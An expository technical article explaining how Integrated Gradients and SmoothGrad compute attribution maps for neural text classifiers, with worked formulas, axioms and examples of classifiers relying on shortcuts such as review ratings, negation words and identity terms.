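# Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad for text classifiers, and what attribution maps can show about shortcut reliance

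## Text classifiers, gradients and shortcuts

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are two techniques for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Integrated Gradients divides the network's score among the input features by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. SmoothGrad averages gradient-based explanations over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Either technique, or both together, produces an attribution map, which gives each input feature an importance score for that prediction. The features are pixels in an image and words or pieces of words in a text. For text, software usually displays the map by colouring the text, with deeper colour for higher scores.

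Much of the interest in attribution maps comes from debugging. A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. It can assign the right label for a bad reason. An attribution map, which colours the words of the text, may be a quick way to find this out, depending on what the colours measure.

### From text to score

A neural text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that the network learned during training. The rest of the network takes these embeddings and computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Much of the research uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapt to a task by further training, or its close relative RoBERTa.

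Write x for the embeddings of the whole text and S(x) for the logit of the class in question. For tasks with two classes, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turn the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = σ(S(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88% and a logit of 5 gives 99.3%. Going on from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point. So a token can double the logit and barely touch the probability, and it matters which of the two an explanation is about. (With more than two classes, the softmax function converts all the logits together.)

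A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in the input. For text classifiers, it is taken with respect to embeddings because words can't change by such small amounts. No word in the vocabulary lies a thousandth of the way from "dull" to "fun", for example. The network can process any list of numbers of the right length, so one can change a single number in an embedding slightly and see how the logit changes. However, nearly all of the resulting vectors correspond to no token, so the gradient describes the network's response to inputs that nobody could type.

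### The gradient as a sensitivity map

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, define the sensitivity map of an image classifier as the gradient of the class score at the input itself:

M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

For a text, M(x) has one entry for each number in each token's embedding. An entry of 0.3 means that raising that number by 0.01, with everything else fixed, would raise the logit by about 0.003.

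Twenty tokens with 768 numbers each (the size in the standard BERT model) give 15,360 entries, and a single coordinate of an embedding has no human-readable meaning. The 768 entries for each token therefore have to be combined. For example, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, add up their absolute values. Other methods exist, and the choice can change the map a good deal. The result is one real number per token, as Sun sets out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

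Raw gradients have two known defects as measures of importance. The first is saturation, which occurs when a feature has already moved the score as far as it can, so the gradient at the input is close to zero even though the feature mattered a great deal. The second is that gradients can fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical to a person, so the value at any one point may be partly an accident. Integrated Gradients is meant to address saturation and SmoothGrad to address fluctuation, which is the reason to combine them. Smilkov and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a map that looks like scattered noise accurately describes what the network does.

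### Shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learns from its training data but that is not expected to hold when the data change slightly.

The clearest example comes from film reviews, which often end with a score such as "7/10" or "3 out of 10". A classifier can predict a review's sentiment from that score. Ross and colleagues found this with a program that searches for small edits that flip a classifier's prediction. Their classifier, a large RoBERTa model, correctly labelled 95.9% of test reviews from IMDB. One review praised the acting, the characters and the comedy and ended with "7/10". When the program changed the score to "4/10" and left the praise intact, the prediction became negative.

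They then looked at the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, where editing at most 5% of the words was enough to change the prediction, and counted which tokens the program changed unusually often. It tended to remove "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when making a prediction negative, and "4/10" when making one positive. The list also included ordinary words such as "horrible", and the count leaves out every review that needed a bigger edit. Ross and colleagues conclude only that when a score is present, the classifier "may ignore the content of the review". This shortcut also spans several tokens. Bastings and colleagues point out that a "3" on its own doesn't indicate a bad review, and neither do "3", "out", "of" and "10" scattered through the text.

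Another well-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit each of these relations. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate something. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction in these datasets. They also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with 34 to 35% for always guessing the most common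 label. Negation explains only part of this result, because even the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent, and the length of the hypothesis also helps predict the label.

The problem persists in newer data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that are not given the premise also do well on datasets written by language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that such a classifier still associates "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" most strongly with contradiction.

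In toxicity detection, the cue is often a word for a group of people. Texts that contain "gay" or "black" are more likely to be abusive in existing training data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues warn in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) that a classifier may therefore judge "She makes me happy to be gay" abusive because of one word. Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, had a similar problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes a test on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, built around 50 identity terms. An early Perspective model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences with "homosexual", "gay" or "lesbian". A later version reduced the problem but did not remove it.

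What counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the classifier to do. The word "awful" is also a surface feature that correlates with a negative label, but nobody objects to a sentiment classifier using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, while a negation word is logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. Numeric ratings fall between these two cases. A "7/10" is evidence of what the reviewer thought, and a rule based on it does harm only when the score is missing, misread or at odds with the text.

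### Why high test accuracy does not reveal them

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on a test set, a random portion of the data held out from training. Any shortcut that works on the training portion will work on the test set too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the layout changed, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position instead of shape. Testing it on more pictures with the old layout could not have shown which of the two it had learned.

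Real text contains exceptions to the shortcut, but they are rare. The MultiNLI training set in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) has 206,175 examples, of which 1,521 combine a negation word with the label "entailment". A classifier that got all such examples wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on a test set with the same proportions.

Sorting the test items reveals the weakness. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which their classifier got right without seeing the premise, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may exist only because the hard items are more difficult in themselves. In the toxicity experiments of Ravuru and Srivastava, a BERT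 classifier had an average accuracy of 92.6% but scored 59.0% on its worst group, where a group is either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one particular identity.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, got a cleaner result by planting the cue themselves. They inserted "honestly" into short texts with a probability that depended on the emotion label, from 0 for neutral texts to 1 for excited ones, and trained BERT on the result. Accuracy was 91.4% on a test set with the same correlation and 20.3% on one with the correlation reversed. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell less, from 63.4% to 36.4%. When they instead correlated the label with formal or casual style, a cue that no single token carries, accuracy on the emotion texts fell from 89.1% to 30.2%.

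Finding a correlation in the data also doesn't show that the classifier uses it. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa and found that neither depended on this pattern. Neither dataset statistics nor test accuracy can show whether a classifier uses a correlation, so one has to examine the classifier itself.

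### Three readings of a coloured text

Suppose that an attribution map of the glowing film review shows "7/10" in deep colour. A reader could take this to mean any of three things:

- The score is sensitive to these tokens: a small change in their embeddings would change the logit.
- The tokens contributed to the score: they account for part of the logit that this review received.
- The classifier relies on the pattern: its predictions change when somebody adds, removes or alters a rating and keeps the rest of the text the same.

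A model's sensitivity to a feature can differ from that feature's contribution to the score, even when the model only multiplies and adds. Suppose the score is 5a + 0.1b, with a = 0 and b = 40. The score is 4, and all of it comes from b, even though the score is fifty times as sensitive to a. Smilkov and colleagues make this point for linear models in general, where the gradient gives a feature's weight and the contribution is that weight times the feature's value. Reliance differs from both because it concerns what happens under edits that a person could actually make, usually across many texts. Computing a map for one text involves no such edit.

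Different methods can therefore disagree about a token without any of them having a bug. Bastings and colleagues show four maps of one sentence from a film review, all for the same BERT model. The token "eastwood" has the highest score in the sentence when tokens are scored by the size of the gradient. It has the lowest score when the gradient is multiplied by the embedding, and also under LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on partly masked copies of the text. Its Integrated Gradients score is in the middle. A developer who suspects that names sway the classifier could find evidence for or against this, depending on which map they used.

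### Faithful or merely plausible

When attribution maps disagree, the most convincing one may still misrepresent the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

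They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier works. On this view, a heat map is a claim about which parts of the input matter more, and that claim needs to be tested.

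The two properties are most likely to conflict when a classifier relies on a shortcut. If it relies on the "7/10", a faithful map colours the rating and leaves the praise pale, and many readers will think the map is broken. A map that colours "outstanding" and "impressed" would make the classifier seem to understand the review and hide its reliance on the rating. Someone who already expects a toxicity classifier to react to "gay" will also be inclined to believe any map that colours the word, whether or not the map is faithful.

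Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be faithful on every input, and they call for measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Six years later, Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions. A developer whose attribution map highlights a rating, the word "never" or an identity word therefore has to decide when such a map supports the claim that the classifier uses a shortcut.

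## How Integrated Gradients divides a score among inputs

Saturation is easiest to see in a network with a single input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, use this one:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(0.6) = 0.6 and ReLU(−1) = 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so a sensitivity map would give x no importance. Multiplying the gradient by x doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is still 0. Yet x is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1.

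The function is flat at the input 2, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't reflect how x changed the output before that point. Integrated Gradients therefore takes the gradient at every point between a reference input, called the baseline, and the real input.

### The formula and its approximation

As before, x is the input and S is the score. Write x′ for the baseline. A number α between 0 and 1 marks a position on the straight line between the two: x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline when α = 0, the input when α = 1 and the halfway point when α = 0.5. The attribution to the i-th entry of the input is

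IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

An attribution is the average gradient along the line (the integral) times how much this entry changes along it (the factor in front). Sundararajan and colleagues state the formula for scores between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, but it works equally well for logits.

In the example, let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2, so the point at position α is 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the score.

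For a real network nobody can work out the integral by hand, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂S(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

With 5 steps in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the result is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 100 steps, the gradient is 1 at 49 points, so the result is 2 × 49/100 = 0.98. The fiftieth point falls on the kink at x = 1, where the gradient does not exist and software conventionally uses 0. With 10 steps, the result is still 0.8 because the fifth point also falls on the kink.

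The error shrinks more regularly for smoother functions. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error. Each step contributes half the rate at which the gradient is changing times the square of the step's length, and the bound is the sum of these contributions. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves the bound. A score whose gradient fluctuates along the line needs more steps than one whose gradient stays nearly constant.

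### Completeness

The attributions for one input add up to a known total. To see why, write g(α) for the score at position α on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all entries of distance times gradient:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a slope from 0 to 1 gives the total change, g(1) − g(0), which is the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one attribution per term. Therefore

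Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline, a property called completeness. If the logit for "positive" is 0.5 at the baseline and 4.5 for a film review, the attributions add up to 4. One token might receive 3, another 2, and the remaining tokens a total of −1. The negative total means that moving those tokens' embeddings away from the baseline lowered the score on balance.

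ReLU networks have kinks, so proving completeness for them takes some care. Completeness can fail even when the score is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which Sundararajan and colleagues assume is enough. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the example of Cantor's staircase, which is continuous and has slope 0 almost everywhere but still climbs from 0 to 1, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for scores that never change faster than some fixed rate and have a gradient at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet these conditions, although the second can fail on some paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the case of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The whole path runs along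 the kink where the two inputs are equal, so Integrated Gradients is undefined. With real embeddings, a path is unlikely to run along a kink by chance.

Completeness provides a way to check whether the number of steps is large enough. The exact attributions must add up to the score difference, so any gap comes from replacing the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the score difference, and they advise developers to measure the gap and add steps if it is too large. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. Step counts also vary widely in recent work. *XU-RS* (2026) applies the method to a language model's prompts and uses 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*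 (2026) reports a gap of under 1% of the output difference on an image network even with 8 steps, the smallest number it tried.

A small gap doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate. The gap is the sum of the errors for all the features, and errors in opposite directions cancel. If one token's score were 0.4 too high and another's 0.4 too low, the two errors would add nothing to the gap. The image study therefore also compared the individual contributions of 16,384 pathways through the network. For the vast majority of its 1,012 images, the lists of top pathways at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with the lists at 512 steps. A developer working with text can run a similar check by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the top tokens stay the same.

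### The axioms one by one

Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since a method that gave the whole score difference to the first token of every text would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues combine it with several other axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable method should have. They relied on axioms because they distrusted experiments, having found no test that could distinguish a bad method from a bad model or from a side effect of altering the data. For example, a common test blanks out the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's score drops, but the score may drop just because the network was not trained on such images.

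Their first axiom, sensitivity (a), requires that if an input differs from the baseline in exactly one feature and the two have different scores, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The saturated function above shows that plain gradients violate this axiom. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two methods for images, also violate it because they pass nothing back through a ReLU that is inactive at the input. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because the unchanged features receive 0 and so, by completeness, the changed feature receives the entire difference in scores.

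Sensitivity (b), which other papers call the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of 0 for any feature that the function does not depend on. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, and the last part of this section compares them with Integrated Gradients. One well-known way of computing them, based on conditional expectations, violates the axiom. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the trained model ignored seven of them. The conditional-expectation method still gave those seven nonzero attributions, because its results depend on which feature values occur together in the data as well as on the model. This is a serious defect for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a token could be highlighted only because it tends to occur with a token that the classifier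 uses.

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same score on every possible input. It rules out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score back through the network layer by layer. The original counterexample is a pair of small networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, including 1 for (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same values for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients avoids this discrepancy because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. For the same reason, its attributions can't be used to distinguish networks that reach the same scores by different internal steps.

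Linearity requires that if one network's score is a weighted sum of the scores of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. If a classifier averages the logits of two models, its attributions must be the average of theirs. Doubling every logit must also double every attribution, so a heat map rescaled to a maximum of 1 no longer satisfies the axiom, even if the original attributions did. Sundararajan and Najmi found large violations of linearity for the conditional-expectation version of Shapley values, even when the model was an average of just two shallow decision trees.

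Finally, symmetry covers pairs of features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the score. If two such features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they must receive equal attributions. Lerma and Lucas illustrate what this excludes with the product x₁ · x₂, a score that needs both features. For any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) inside the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution to x₁ is the area under the path and the attribution to x₂ is the area above it. If the path raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂, there is no area under it, and x₂ receives all the credit. The straight diagonal cuts the square in half and gives each feature 0.5.

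### Whether the straight path is the only one

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that their method is essentially the only one that satisfies the axioms. They first argued that every method satisfying implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness is a path method, which means that it adds up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found an error in each step.

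Lerma and Lucas showed that symmetry alone does not force the path to be a straight line. Symmetry restricts the path only when two interchangeable features have equal baseline values and equal input values. In every other case the path can curve, and they give a formula for one that is straight exactly when the axiom applies. They admit that this curve is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line, but the straight line is then chosen for its simplicity.

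The first step rests on a theorem from economics, which Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* for dividing the cost of a joint project among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, extra demand never lowers the project's cost, and no user's share is negative. But a classifier's score can fall when a word appears, so some attributions have to be negative. Once negative values are allowed, the four axioms are also satisfied by paths that double back, such as one that raises a feature, lowers it and raises it again on the way to the input. The resulting methods do not have the form the theorem specifies, so the original claim is false.

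Lundstrom and colleagues repair it with one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the score, then no feature may receive a negative attribution. With this addition, the only methods left are those that follow a path on which no feature ever turns back, or that average over several such paths. (They prove this for smooth functions and extend it, with some technical conditions, to ReLU networks.)

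That still leaves a large family. In 2023 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four separate results that narrow it down to Integrated Gradients:

| Methods considered | Properties that only Integrated Gradients has |
| --- | --- |
| Methods that follow a single path on which no feature turns back | symmetry, scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality |
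| All methods that use a baseline | linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods that use a baseline, for smooth functions only | a fixed rule for products of powers, continuity |

Scale invariance means that a feature's units make no difference, so a model that takes a temperature gets the same attributions in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the score depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the score is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first receives at least as much attribution per unit of distance travelled. For ReLU networks, this result needs either a modified version of that axiom or non-decreasing positivity as well. The rule for products of powers gives each feature credit in proportion to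 its exponent. If the score is x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ and the baseline is zero, x₁ receives 100/101 of the score and x₂ receives 1/101. Continuity then extends the rule to other smooth functions by requiring that the attributions for increasingly accurate polynomial approximations approach those for the function itself.

These results are sound, but they support Integrated Gradients only to the extent that one wants the extra axioms. Proportionality makes good sense for investors who pool their money and share the return, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the coordinates of a word embedding. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for a machine-learning model, and they think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion: axioms determine the formula for the attributions once someone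 has chosen a path, but the choice of path remains open.

### The baseline as part of the question

The path also needs a starting point, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" For the saturated function, the input 2 has an attribution of 1 when the baseline is 0, but an attribution of 0 when the baseline is 1, because the score is the same at 1 and 2. Both attributions are correct, since each measures the change in the score from its own baseline.

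A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline receives an attribution of exactly zero, however steep the gradient is, because the formula multiplies the integral by the difference between the two values. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blackbird. The usual baseline for images is a black picture, so the bird's black pixels receive zero attribution even if the network uses them to recognise the bird. Some researchers average the attributions over several baselines, such as a black picture and a white one, or a sample of training images. The averaged attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines.

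This dependence can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant whom a model has turned down for a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant but a different education, age receives zero attribution even if the model uses it, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

Sundararajan and colleagues generally recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up roughly the whole score. They add that the baseline should also carry no signal, because an image can be altered to score near zero while still being full of content, and the attributions may then partly reflect that content. For text, they use an all-zero embedding, which doesn't correspond to any valid text.

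### Two meanings of contribution

There is more than one way to divide the score, even with the same model, input and baseline. The main alternative to Integrated Gradients is the Shapley-Shubik method, a form of the Shapley value that comes from the same literature on cost sharing. It switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and records how much the score changes at each switch. It does this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

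Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the score rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ the whole way, and Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit. Under Shapley-Shubik, whichever feature comes first changes nothing, because the other one is still 0, and whichever comes second raises the score to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each receives 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Shapley values in a similar example with the input (5, 1), but working through the two orders gives 0.5 each there as well.)

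Integrated Gradients and Shapley-Shubik both satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance, symmetry and both forms of sensitivity, but they define a contribution differently. Integrated Gradients credits only x₁, the feature that limits the score, because raising x₁ would raise the score and raising x₂ would not. Shapley-Shubik credits both features because both are needed to reach the score. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

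Integrated Gradients and Shapley-Shubik are closely related. The mixtures of baseline and input form a cube with one dimension per feature. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal through the middle of the cube, while Shapley-Shubik averages over routes along its edges. Sundararajan and Najmi show that cutting each feature into ever smaller pieces and computing Shapley values for the pieces leads to Integrated Gradients. The two methods agree exactly for some functions, such as the product x₁ · x₂, where both give each feature half the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that only one method satisfies a set of standard axioms when the score is a sum of products, with no feature appearing twice in the same product, plus any function of each feature alone. It also proves that this uniqueness fails for functions outside that class, and neural networks generally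 fall outside it. For (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of zero and the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the score of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley-Shubik divides it into 170 and 46.

Integrated Gradients is practical because it takes less computation than switching features on one at a time. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and there are far too many possible orders to try them all. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while Integrated Gradients takes a few hundred gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that the mixtures along the edges, with some pixels real and others black, may distort the result because they are unlike anything in the training data. Points on the diagonal are dimmed versions of the whole picture. This argument is weaker for text, because a half-strength embedding resembles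 the training data no more than a missing word does.

The diagonal is still not necessarily the right way to define contribution for someone who wants to know what a classifier relies on. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing an attribution with the causal effect of changing a feature. In the min example, Integrated Gradients gives x₂ an attribution of exactly 0, yet setting x₂ back to 0 while leaving x₁ unchanged would lower the score from 1 to 0.

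## How SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad averages gradients at points close to the input, where gradients can fluctuate sharply, whereas Integrated Gradients collects them along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the fluctuation on a single pixel of a photograph. They gradually added a tiny random perturbation to the photograph and tracked the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They point out that training gives no reason to expect smooth derivatives. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump wherever a unit's input crosses zero.

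An invented score with one input shows how the gradient can fluctuate so much while the score barely moves:

S(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, so the score rises by about 1 when x rises by 1. But the slope of the sine term is 10 × cos(1000x), so the gradient of the whole score swings between −9 and 11. A sensitivity map taken at one point could show x as strongly positive, strongly negative or irrelevant.

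### The formula and the first evidence

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a sensitivity map for each copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ₌₁ⁿ M(x + εₖ)

M is the sensitivity map from before, and the entries of each εₖ are Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The method has two settings, the noise level σ and the number of samples n. It requires n gradient computations and no retraining.

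Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They expressed the noise level as a percentage of the range of pixel values, so 10% noise on a scale from 0 to 255 has a standard deviation of 25.5. Noise levels of 10 to 20% best balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image, although the ideal level varied from image to image. Increasing the number of samples beyond 50 hardly changed the maps.

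These findings rely on visual inspection, because nobody knew what the correct maps were. Smilkov and colleagues checked whether the highlights stayed on the object, and whether the maps for two classes in one image highlighted different objects. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients also made its maps more coherent.

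Coherence measures only how plausible a map looks, so it is a poor standard for finding shortcuts. The display also matters. For ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues took absolute values, and they capped the most extreme pixel values because a few of these could otherwise leave the rest of a map almost black.

The SmoothGrad paper also presented its explanation for the improvement, that noisy maps come from noisy gradients, as a conjecture. Noise might instead affect some textures more than others, for example. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its maps, still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

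### The gradient of a blurred classifier

It is clearer what the average computes. Define a new score by averaging the old one over all possible noisy copies of the input:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

E stands for the average over the noise. Mathematicians call this operation convolution with a Gaussian, and image editors call it Gaussian blur. Here it blurs the classifier's score as a function of its input, not the photograph or the text. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

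∂S_σ(x) / ∂x = E[M(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as n grows. Sarpong and Commey note that this identity is exact under mild conditions on how fast the gradient grows. A SmoothGrad map is therefore a correct sensitivity map of a blurred version of the classifier, not of the classifier that makes the predictions.

Blurring the invented score with σ = 0.01 leaves the x term unchanged and multiplies the sine term by e^(−50), which is practically zero. The smoothed gradient is therefore 1 everywhere, as it should be. The positive and negative swings cancel only if the gradients keep their signs until after averaging. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging absolute values breaks the identity, so the result is not the gradient of any blurred model. In this example, the average of the absolute values is about 6.4 instead of 1. Software that takes absolute values before averaging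 will keep much of the fluctuation the user wanted to remove.

In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) build a general theory on the same idea. They treat smoothing as convolution with a kernel, a function that sets how much weight each nearby point receives, and treat random sampling as a way to estimate the result. They prove that the estimate is correct on average and converges as the number of samples grows. The kernel alone determines the limit, which returns to the original gradient only as the kernel narrows to a single point. The Gaussian is one of many possible kernels, and they propose four others. Their definition requires the kernel to be zero outside a bounded region. A Gaussian does not meet this condition, but the blurred-classifier identity does not need it. Unlike the axioms behind Integrated Gradients, this theory does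 not single out one method as the right one.

An earlier analysis seems to contradict this account. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand the average as a Taylor series. For a single input, it begins

M̂(x) ≈ M(x) + (σ²/2) × M″(x) + (σ⁴/8) × M⁗(x) + …

This series contains the original gradient plus higher derivatives weighted by powers of the noise level σ. They conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient because the series has no separate term for smoothing, but the higher-order terms can do the smoothing. For a gradient of the form cos(kx), the series adds up to cos(kx) × e^(−k²σ²/2), the same wave with a smaller amplitude. The expansion does show that SmoothGrad's result differs from the gradient at the input by an amount that depends on σ.

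### Sampling error and the choice of noise level

A SmoothGrad map differs from the gradient at the input because averaging over noisy inputs blurs the gradient and because using a limited number of samples adds random error. More samples reduce only the random error.

SmoothGrad can give a nonzero value where the plain gradient is 0. For example, the saturating function from the discussion of Integrated Gradients, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. A noisy copy of that input has a gradient of 1 if the noise moves it below 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected SmoothGrad average is therefore the probability that the noise is below −1, which is 0.159 for Gaussian noise with σ = 1.

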